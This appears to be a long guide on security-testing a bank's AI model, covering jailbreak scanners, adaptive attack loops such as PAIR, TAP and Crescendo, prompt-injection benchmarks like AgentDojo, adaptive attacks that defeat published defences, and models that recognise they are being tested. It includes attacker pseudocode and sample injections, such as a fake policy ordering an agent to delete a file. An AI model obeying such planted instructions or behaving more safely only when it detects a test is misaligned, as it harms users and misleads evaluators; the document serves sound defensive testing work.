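A scan with fixed probes calls the target once for each repetition of each prompt in each probe. If the bank picks 20 probes with 100 prompts each and keeps garak's default of five repetitions, the scan makes 20 × 100 × 5 = 10,000 calls. At two seconds per call, making them one at a time takes about five and a half hours. Garak's documentation recommends sending 32 requests at once to a remotely hosted model, which would cut the time to about ten minutes if the server could keep up. A full default run can need 80,000 calls or more, which would take nearly two days one at a time. Adaptive probes and detectors that use a language model add the computation needed to run those models.

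Fewer repetitions save time but are more likely to miss attacks that work only occasionally. If a prompt works 20% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With two tries the chance falls to 36%, and with one try to 20%. garak's maintainers recommend at least two tries. The bank could also lower the limit on prompts per probe, normally 256, though this makes the results less accurate. The bank should probably run a small selection of the attacks after every minor change and the full set before a release.

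### What fixed attacks do well and what they miss

A fixed-probe scan takes a few hours of computing and checks the assistant against many attacks that nobody at the bank would have thought of. The staff need little knowledge of machine learning to run it. Because the prompts stay the same, the bank can repeat the scan after changing the model or its instructions and see whether the success rates have changed, as long as it also keeps the scanner's version and settings the same. The results will still vary a little, since the model's replies are partly random and a few probes produce slightly different text each time.

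The main weakness is that a fixed prompt cannot be adapted after a refusal. A person who is refused can rephrase the request, ask for something milder or approach the subject gradually over ten messages. Even if the assistant resists all of garak's single prompts, the bank does not know how it would respond to someone who does this. garak's adaptive probes help, but testers have to make sure they are switched on.

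Stock prompts also miss harms that are specific to one application, since no public probe includes the names of the bank's customers or the rules for which of them may see which account. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not deal with weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls. A scan through the chat window also does not test what happens when an attacker plants a letter in the document store. The bank has to write these tests itself, or at least describe its rules to a tool that can write them.

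A set of probes also goes out of date as new attacks appear, and some collections stop growing. Giskard's *Generate security tests with LLM Scan*, which documents the company's earlier tool, notes that its open-source vulnerability database is based on 2023 data and gets no regular updates. Updating a scanner adds newer attacks but makes the new results harder to compare with the old ones. When the bank updates, it can run the old and new versions once on the same assistant to avoid mistaking a change in the scanner for a change in the assistant.

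Finally, developers can train their models on public probes, either on purpose or because the prompts end up in text collected from the web. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot", where scores keep rising while less and less of the test resembles real attacks. Their GPT-2 attacker had this problem because it learned from public red-teaming conversations that developers had already used to make models safer. Rerunning the scan with paraphrased prompts can help detect the effect. If attacks that used to fail now often succeed, the model has probably learned to refuse particular wordings, and its original score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new attack. The bank can also keep some test prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

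## How do adaptive tools attack a model that resists the first attempt?

Training a model to refuse the wordings in public probes protects it less against adaptive tools, which write new attacks during the test. These tools search for attacks in different ways, but nearly all run the same loop.

### The loop

Suppose the bank's testers want to know whether a persistent customer could get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. They give this goal to a second language model, the attacker model. The attacker model writes a message, the tool sends it to the assistant, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives its message, the reply and the score, and writes a new message.

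```
history = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    message = attacker model's next attack, given goal and history
    reply   = target's answer to message
    score   = judge's verdict on reply, given goal
    if score counts as success:
        save the conversation and stop
    add message, reply and score to history
report "no success within the budget"
```

The budget limits the number of messages, the number of conversation turns or the amount of text the models process. The loop stops at the first success, so testers have to repeat the successful attack to learn how often it works.

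### Three published strategies

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, is the simplest of the well-known strategies. It runs 30 copies of the loop in parallel and allows each copy three attempts, so the target receives at most 90 messages per goal. The attacker model receives the full history of its own copy, while the target receives each message without any history. The attacker model must assess its last attempt before writing the next, which improves the results slightly. Some copies instruct the attacker model to use role-play, and others instruct it to use logical argument or an appeal to authority.

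Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are out of date. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests with the open-weight model Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.1. Each copy of the attacker was most likely to succeed on its first or second message. The first message uses no feedback, so PAIR's success may come as much from its many fresh starts as from its revisions.

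Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a search that follows several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Their strategy, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), repeats four steps up to ten times:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every attempt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards any variation that has drifted away from the goal.
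3. The tool sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator model scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. If nothing has succeeded, the tool keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts and deletes the others.

These settings allow at most 400 messages to the target per goal, but TAP usually sent far fewer. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 94% of 50 requests and sent 16 messages on average, compared with 78% and 40 messages for PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and sent 116 messages on average. Removing the branching cut TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing the check for drift cut it only to 72%, but raised the average number of messages from 23 to 55. When GPT-4o was protected by Llama Guard, a model that filters harmful replies, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests but sent 50 messages on average.

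PAIR and TAP look for one message that works by itself. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with a harmless general question about the subject. Each later message refers to something in the target's replies and asks for a little more. If the target refuses, the automated version can backtrack by deleting the refused exchange from the conversation and trying a different step. Testers can't edit the conversation history in the bank's chat window, so they would have to start a new conversation and work back to the same point.

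A defence that stops single-message attacks can fail against a multi-turn attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test on a model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. Earlier research had found that this training cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%. The researchers used PyRIT to run Crescendo with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attack, and PyRIT's scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. The scorer did not always agree with the researchers' own definition of success, so they also ran five attacks by hand to check the result.

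The table gives the upper limits for one run at one goal, using the settings in these studies. Each message to the target also requires a call to the attacker model and at least one call to a judge.

| Strategy | Most messages to the target | Most calls to all models | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90 | About 270 | A quick first check, or an application that treats each message separately |
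| TAP | 400 | About 1,600 | Important goals that PAIR failed to reach |
| Crescendo | About 20 | About 60 | A chatbot that remembers the conversation |

Crescendo may need more messages than it appears to here, because the 2025 study ran it 20 times for each goal, which could mean 400 messages. Resistant targets cost the most to test, because the loop ends early only when an attack succeeds. Chao and colleagues put PAIR's average cost against Vicuna at about three cents per request. TAP cost less than $3 per request with GPT-4 as the evaluator, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. Both figures reflect prices at the time. Testers cannot reliably predict which strategy will break a particular target, so the makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, recommend running several and comparing the results.

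Published success rates for these strategies on the leading models of 2026 are scarce. Newer targets have had more safety training, but testers can also use much more capable attacker models than the ones in these experiments, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

### PyRIT's parts

PyRIT provides the loop as a set of interchangeable parts. Microsoft's 2024 paper on the toolkit describes six and calls the attack strategies "orchestrators".

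| Part | What it does | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Connects PyRIT to a system that receives its messages | The support assistant |
| Dataset | Holds prompts, and templates with a gap for a request | A list of requests that the assistant must refuse |
| Converter | Changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it | Translation into another language |
| Attack strategy | Decides what to send next and when to stop | Crescendo |
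| Scorer | Judges replies with a rule, a classifier or a language model | A search for a test customer's account number |
| Memory | Stores messages, replies and scores | Evidence for a finding |

The attacker model and any model that acts as a scorer also connect to PyRIT as targets, so they are easy to swap. A target can also send an email or put text on a web page instead of prompting a model, so the bank's testers could use one to plant a letter in the document store. Converters range from simple ciphers to language models that change a prompt's tone, and some turn text into images or speech. The memory stores each prompt before and after conversion, because a tester reading the log later might not recognise the request in an encoded message without the original.

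The 2024 paper includes two demonstrations. In the first, PyRIT used GPT-4o to attack Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. It extracted the passwords for the first four of ten increasingly difficult levels. In one conversation, GPT-4o asked general questions about password security until the chatbot volunteered its own password. The paper gives no success rates and no results for the harder levels, so the demonstration shows that the loop works but provides little evidence of how strong it is.

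In the second, more realistic demonstration, Microsoft spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate versions of its Phi-3 models across 15 categories of harm before releasing them. For text, the team imitated a low-skilled attacker and an intermediate one, using both single messages and conversations of five or eight turns. PyRIT ran the low-skilled attacker's conversations automatically, while people tested the Crescendo-like ones by hand. Developers then retrained the models to fix the problems, and the red team tested them again. After several rounds, the percentage of harmful replies had fallen in every category. These percentages don't estimate what ordinary users would see, because the team wrote the prompts to provoke harm.

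Microsoft's toolkit had reached version 1.2.1 by early December 2026. It can connect to models from most large providers and to complete applications, including through an automated web browser, so the bank could attack the same chat page its customers use.

The command-line scanner combines a target with a scenario, which packages attack strategies, datasets and scoring for one kind of test. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists scenarios for jailbreaks, data leaks, scams and psychosocial harm, among others, including one that reproduces garak's encoding probes. The `pyrit_scan` command runs one scenario and exits, which suits automatic tests after a software change, while `pyrit_shell` stays open so that a tester can explore and compare runs. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Command-Line Frontends*, `pyrit_scan` returns zero for success and a non-zero code for errors. An automated pipeline should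 still read the scores, since a run can finish without errors after finding a serious weakness.

CoPyRIT, the graphical interface, lets people attack a system by hand in a browser and review the results. Someone who knows the bank's products but cannot program could use it to follow up on a suspicious reply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found limitations in how the toolkit tracks an agent's state.

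### Promptfoo

Promptfoo starts from a "purpose", a description of the application. The bank would describe what the assistant does, who uses it, which data it can reach and which data it must never reveal. Components called plugins then use a language model to write attacks for particular weaknesses, such as access to another customer's records, with five attacks per plugin by default. Strategies determine how those attacks reach the target. Some only encode the text, while others run an adaptive loop. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the loop uses earlier attempts to write follow-up attacks until one works or the tool reaches its limit.

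Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains that the same description guides both the attacks and the grading. A gap in it can therefore weaken both. If the bank forgets to mention that uploaded letters are private, Promptfoo may not try to extract them, and may not count it as a failure when the assistant quotes one. Users can add their own rules, each with its own tests, give separate descriptions for different kinds of user, and supply examples of replies that should pass or fail.

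Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists a tree search based on TAP, Crescendo, and a simpler method that repeatedly refines one message. Promptfoo now recommends two newer strategies for most users, though it rates both as expensive. Meta Agent sorts attacks into types and learns which types work on the target. Hydra holds conversations that branch when an approach fails, and it reuses successful tactics in later tests of the same scan. Testers still choose what to look for, although newer agents can plan and run whole campaigns.

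NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) reports a small independent trial. The security firm built a deliberately weak chatbot that could look up the weather, fetch company documents and send email. One test user was allowed only to look up the weather, but the chatbot relied entirely on its language model to enforce this limit. The reported percentages are consistent with 15 tests, the default number for the three plugins used. Promptfoo's grader detected one successful attack, and the tester found a second by reading the replies. The number of successful attacks rose to four with an iterative strategy.

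Promptfoo lists an expected "ASR increase" of 60–80% for that strategy, but this trial is too small to test the estimate, and a rise from two to four could easily be chance. A more informative result is that one attack succeeded without a jailbreak. The attacker model posed as a new employee and politely asked for a supplier's price list. The bank should prevent this kind of failure with ordinary code that checks the customer's permissions before any tool runs.

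Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company. According to its code repository, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and still free to use under the MIT licence, as Webster and D'Angelo had promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. OpenAI recommends it as the replacement for its own Evals product, according to *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026). OpenAI's *Red teaming* also offers a managed service for large companies.

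OpenAI, the new owner, sells some of the models that people test with Promptfoo, and Promptfoo also uses an OpenAI model by default to generate attacks and grade replies. Anyone comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's should also have a different model grade the replies. Outsiders can inspect the published code, but in the free edition both recommended strategies rely partly on remote servers. Remote generation and grading also affect privacy, because the bank's description and the assistant's replies may leave the bank's machines. Users can switch to local generation, though Promptfoo warns that the attacks are generally worse. Either way, the bank should run these tests with invented customers.

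### Where the loop can mislead

A run can produce a low ASR because the attacker model was weak. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three attacker models and got success rates of 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because its safety training made it less useful for attacking. Some models refuse to write attacks at all, and Mehrotra and colleagues note that an evaluator model can also refuse to score harmful text. Promptfoo warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test cases. The bank can avoid this by running an open-weight attacker model on its own machines, but the model must be capable enough to write effective attacks. Before trusting a low ASR, the bank should read a sample of the attacker model's messages, because a run in which many of them are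 refusals has tested the target very little.

Adaptive runs are also hard to reproduce. Chao and colleagues had the attacker model choose its words partly at random to get more varied attacks. One different reply early on can change the rest of a conversation. Hydra's memory carries over from one test to the next, so the order of the tests can affect the results. Companies also update the models they host. A report should therefore name the versions of the attacker model, target and judge, and state the budget and the number of runs.

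If the bank replaced its model and only replayed attacks that had worked on the old one, it could badly overestimate the new model's resistance. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on Claude 3 Opus, where only 6 worked. When TAP attacked Claude 3 Opus directly, it succeeded on 60% of the requests. Replays are useful after small changes, but testing a new model requires a new search. Replaying saved conversations is also less reliable because later messages may make no sense once the target's earlier replies have changed.

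The loop can also end on a scoring error instead of a real success, because it keeps trying until the scorer reports a success, and each extra attempt is another chance for a mistake. If a scorer wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success over 90 harmless replies is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%. The attacker model can make this worse by imitating whatever has scored well before. In one printed conversation from PyRIT's Gandalf demonstration, the chatbot gives the password with a letter wrong and the scorer still accepts it, though this could be a misprint. A tester can guard against false successes by having a person, or a second judge that took no part in the search, review each reported success.

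A target may be unsafe even if no attack succeeds within the budget. If 30 independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10% per run (at 95% confidence). A small budget can also leave whole types of attack untried, as Giskard's *Scan API* warns about its own scanner. Even a large budget covers only the strategies that the testers chose. TAP succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 2, but Mehrotra and colleagues quote a rate of 54% for GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for strings that make it comply. GCG needed about 256,000 queries per request. Its result is also uncertain, since Chao and colleagues measured only 2% on a different set of requests with a different judge. The bank still cannot ignore this kind of attack, because its model's weights are public.

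## What do benchmarks add to an assessment?

An adaptive attack on the bank's assistant gives a result for one target, one attacker model and one judge. To learn whether another open-weight model would resist attacks better, the bank has to attack both models in the same way. A benchmark fixes the tasks, the effort allowed for each attack and the judge, so a difference in scores mostly reflects a difference between the systems.

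### What a benchmark has to fix

Settings that look trivial can change a score a lot. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. The papers differed even in how much text the target wrote before the judge read it, and changing this setting alone could move the ASR by up to 30%. The attack budget also affects the score, so a model that faces up to 400 messages per goal from TAP will tend to look weaker than one that faces 90 from PAIR.

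Studies also define success differently. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if the code it writes doesn't work, because the benchmark is meant to measure safeguards separately from skill. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require a reply that fulfils the harmful request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) cite these differences in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* as one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates. The choice of judge also affects results. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges with expert labels on 300 prompts and replies in *JailbreakBench*. A rule that searches for certain phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, HarmBench's judge 78% and the language model Llama 3 70B 91%.

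Because everything in a benchmark is fixed in advance, it misses any problem nobody listed. A human tester who notices the assistant quoting one customer's letter to another can drop the plan and investigate, while a benchmark run continues to the next item.

### Benchmarks of harmful requests

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. An attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the target replies, and a classifier decides whether the attack worked. For 100 of the text behaviours, the request includes background material that makes the help more specific. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to a sample of these and found none, but found answers for half of a sample from an older collection, AdvBench. The difference matters because a model adds little danger by repeating what a search engine already provides.

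Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. None of the attacks worked well against all the models, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. The models are now obsolete, so the individual scores are only of historical interest.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours, but it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. One harmful item asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that blocks both is probably blocking the whole subject. The benchmark also publishes attack prompts and the models' replies, so other researchers can check whether a reported attack worked.

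HarmBench is still in use. Srivastava and colleagues list it as one of only five benchmark datasets they found in the red-teaming literature, and researchers testing defences in late 2025 took their harmful requests from it. Its main limitation is that it normally tests one message at a time. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with conversations on the same models. The difference in success rate ranged from −35 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a single-message score is a poor guide to how a model handles a long conversation.

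AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also benchmarks computing speed. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, covering 12 categories of hazard. About half of the prompts are public, for practice, and MLCommons keeps the official test set private. A group of AI judges scores the replies, and each system receives a grade. MLCommons reports in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that the AILuminate family had covered 109 models.

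Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark appeared in October 2026. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests from the public set and sent each to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain | Unsafe replies, under attack | Gap (percentage points) |
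|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
| All 11 hazards tested | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

The models refused almost every plain request about violent crime, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. Role-play and templates worked best, producing unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encodings and small wording changes stayed below 15%. A low rate for encodings may only mean that the models could not decode the request, as with garak's ROT13 probe.

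The gap is hard to interpret. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks, misunderstood the disguised requests, or written replies that the judges could not decode. A model can also have a small gap because it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, so it makes sense to run JailbreakBench's harmless half as well.

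The judges are another weak point. In a set of human-labelled replies, they flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If they did this throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would have 37.9% of its replies flagged, about twice the reported average under attack. The labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge than the rest, and the true error rate in the benchmark is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, and they put more trust in the grades, which compare each model with a fixed reference model. But a model can earn a "Very Good" grade with up to half the reference model's rate of unsafe replies, so the bank should still look at the model's own rate.

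In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI launched a benchmark that measures how much an attack would cost. Its toolkit combines known jailbreak techniques and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and above $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the tests found no universal jailbreak. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four results assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. A cost is still easier to connect to a threat model than an attack success rate, because the bank can ask whether its likely attackers would spend that much.

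### AgentDojo and the two sides of agent security

Harmful requests are a small part of the bank's problem, since its assistant also reads customers' letters and sends email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank, each with tools the agent can use and data the tools can change.

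Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the simulated bank, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The benchmark places an instruction in data the agent will read, telling it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

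The first version paired every user task with every attacker goal within each environment. The simulated bank had 16 tasks and 9 goals, which made 144 tests, and the four environments together had 629 tests. By June 2026 the total had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
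- Utility under attack is the share of attacked tests in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- Targeted ASR is the share of attacked tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

All three measures are necessary because an agent that never does anything has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero. In the original experiments, the more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a cybersecurity model, shows how a guard can improve one score and ruin another. It tested two versions of a guard on 32 AgentDojo tasks, using two fixed attacks.

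| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 64) | Unattacked tasks completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| System 1 | 4 | 13 |
| System 2 | 2 | 22 |

Both guards clearly lowered ASR, but they also stopped the agent from completing some of its tasks. With the System 1 guard, the agent failed to finish ten tasks that it had previously completed. A simple pattern-matching guard blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

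How users phrase their requests also affects the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a tool that generates new injections for AgentDojo's tasks. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simulated bank, the tool's success rate ranged from 13.9% on tasks the user had fully specified to 66.7% on those that left the most for the agent to decide. A request like "do whatever this letter asks" is therefore much riskier than one like "send this form to the address on my account".

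### Running public and private tests together

Each benchmark comes with its own code, settings and format for results. An evaluation harness lets a team run many benchmarks in the same way and add its own tests. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open-source software in 2024, is a well-known example. A test in Inspect has a dataset of inputs, a solver that gets an answer from the model (and may let it use tools over many steps), and a scorer that marks the answer. The user chooses the model separately, so the same test can run on several models without changes.

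The bank could use JailbreakBench's requests as one dataset and write a second, private one with 50 letters that contain planted instructions. The scorer for the private test would check a test mailbox for messages to the wrong address. Inspect would run both tests on each candidate model and log every message and score in the same format. To test the complete assistant, the bank's developers would have to write a connector that sends each input through the application. Inspect makes the runs consistent but doesn't verify that the tests are sound, so a scorer that checks the wrong mailbox would report a perfect result every time.

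AgentDojo is also partly a harness, because testers can add new tasks, defences and attacks. To add an attack, a tester only has to write a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it this way because they thought a fixed set of attacks would be too easy to defend against.

### Good scores that collapse under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this worry on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, stayed close to each defence's original tests but replaced the fixed or weak attacks with ones adapted to the defence. Some attacks trained a language model to write better prompts by rewarding it for progress. Others had a language model alter the most promising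 prompts from a pool, and others used the target's weights to guide the search. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
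| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and the reported rate for Meta SecAlign was 2%. In a subset of the scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, and human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people had the chance to find one attack that worked. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure. One was worded as a new company policy requiring the agent to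 delete a certain file whenever it moved a meeting.

These percentages do not predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their attacks on the classifiers used the classifier's confidence score for each attempt, which an outsider attacking the bank would not normally have. But the bank's model is public, and an attacker who guessed which public classifier the bank used could practice against both the model and the classifier in private. The study is strong evidence that a near-zero ASR on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how well a system would resist a determined attacker.

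Later work found smaller rebounds in attack success. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign's attack success rate rose more than fourfold, from 1.9% on AgentDojo, when the tasks and injections became harder. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence and never with PIGuard, while AutoDojo's generated attacks succeeded against PIGuard 8.2% of the time. This rebound may be smaller because the newer model is harder to attack, or because AutoDojo searches less thoroughly than Nasr and colleagues did. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a large loss given that the fixed attack mostly failed even without a defence.

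### Saturation, leaked answers and models that recognise a test

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison once most systems get nearly the same score. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran one of AgentDojo's stock attacks on two current models in the simulated bank, and neither carried out the attacker's goal in any of 20 tests. With so small a sample, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 14%. But testers can no longer use this attack to tell which of the two models is safer, or whether a new defence helps.

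Benchmarks of what models can do also saturate. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Simon Willison reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it and that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second test supported the original result, but without it OpenAI could not have determined whether Astra's score reflected skill or memory.

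Keeping test material private reduces the risk of contamination. HarmBench publishes its test items and asks developers not to tune on them, which relies on trust. MLCommons withholds its jailbreak prompts and the details of its judges, but lets approved auditors inspect them. Withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The plain requests in its jailbreak benchmark still come from AILuminate's public set, so developers could have trained on those.

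Another solution is to keep collecting new attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition in which people try to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, covering 41 harmful behaviours. The organisers published the software but withheld most of the attacks. Human red teamers thus supply the benchmark items. However, participating laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and could train on them, so a better score in a later round could mean that a model has learned those particular attacks.

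Keeping tests secret does not help if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning that a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded the card's stated limitations to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. The bank can make its private tests harder to recognise by using realistic letters, ordinary names and the assistant's normal instructions.

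### Where a benchmark score is useful

The bank can use benchmarks to narrow its choice of base model. Differences as large as those FAR.AI found are worth acting on, even if the exact costs are uncertain, but the bank should not rely on a difference of two or three points unless somebody has checked that it exceeds the variation between runs. The bank should also compare the versions it could actually deploy, since a hosted product's score may reflect the effect of filters that do not come with the downloaded weights.

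Once the bank has chosen a model, a benchmark gives it a baseline for judging defences. It can run AgentDojo before and after adding an injection filter and reject the filter if the agent completes far fewer ordinary tasks. It can then rerun the same tests after every update, keeping the judge and settings unchanged. If the ASR jumps from 3% to 15% after a change to the assistant's instructions, the developers can start by examining that change. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of safety, because the update may have opened an attack route that the benchmark doesn't test.

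Whatever the assistant's benchmark score, the testers still have to attack the bank's own system before release. AgentDojo's simulated bank does not contain the real bank's document store, email tool or rules about who may see which account.

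## How are classical machine-learning models tested?

The bank's fraud classifier takes no prompts, so testers attack it by changing the details of a payment and watching the score. Researchers studied these attacks long before chatbots became popular and can describe the main ones exactly. Testers have a harder time making sure that each altered payment is one a thief could really make.

### Four kinds of attack

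IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, which describes a testing library of the same name, divides the threats into evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning.

A thief who has taken over a customer's account might try to evade the classifier by making a transfer smaller and sending it at a busier time of day, until its score falls below the level at which the bank holds payments.

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the answers. If the fraud score is a weighted sum of three features plus a constant, and the attacker can see exact scores, four queries are enough for a perfect copy. Setting every feature to zero reveals the constant, and raising each feature by one in turn reveals its weight. Real classifiers are usually more complicated, and an attacker normally learns only whether a payment went through, so copying one takes far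 more queries and the copy is less accurate. Testers can measure the risk by training a copy on a fixed number of answers and checking how often it agrees with the original. They should check this on fraudulent payments in particular, because a useless copy that approves everything would agree with the original on almost all ordinary payments.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can work because models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on. If the bank trained its classifier partly on confirmed fraud cases, an attacker might learn that a certain customer had been a victim. To test for this, the bank's testers could take 500 payments from the training data and 500 similar ones that the developers had kept out, then try to tell them apart using only the classifier's scores. Guessing would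 be right about half the time, so a much higher success rate shows a leak. The testers should also look for individual records that they can identify with near certainty, because an average close to 50% could hide a few of these.

Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Suppose the bank retrains its classifier every month and treats a payment as legitimate unless somebody disputes it. Criminals could send hundreds of small payments to a shop they own, dispute none of them, and use the shop to collect stolen money once the classifier has learned to score it as safe. Querying the current model would not reveal this weakness, so the testers need a separate copy of the training system. There they can add a known number of such records, retrain the model and compare its scores for payments to that shop before and after, since its overall accuracy may hardly change.

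Evasion usually deserves the most testing time, because a thief can attempt it without access to the bank's systems and makes money as soon as it works.

### How testers measure a change

Most evasion tests start from an input that the model gets right and search for a small change that makes it wrong. The perturbation limit is the largest change that the tester allows. Testers usually express it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size:

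- The L0 norm counts how many features changed.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, found by squaring the changes, adding them and taking the square root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature.

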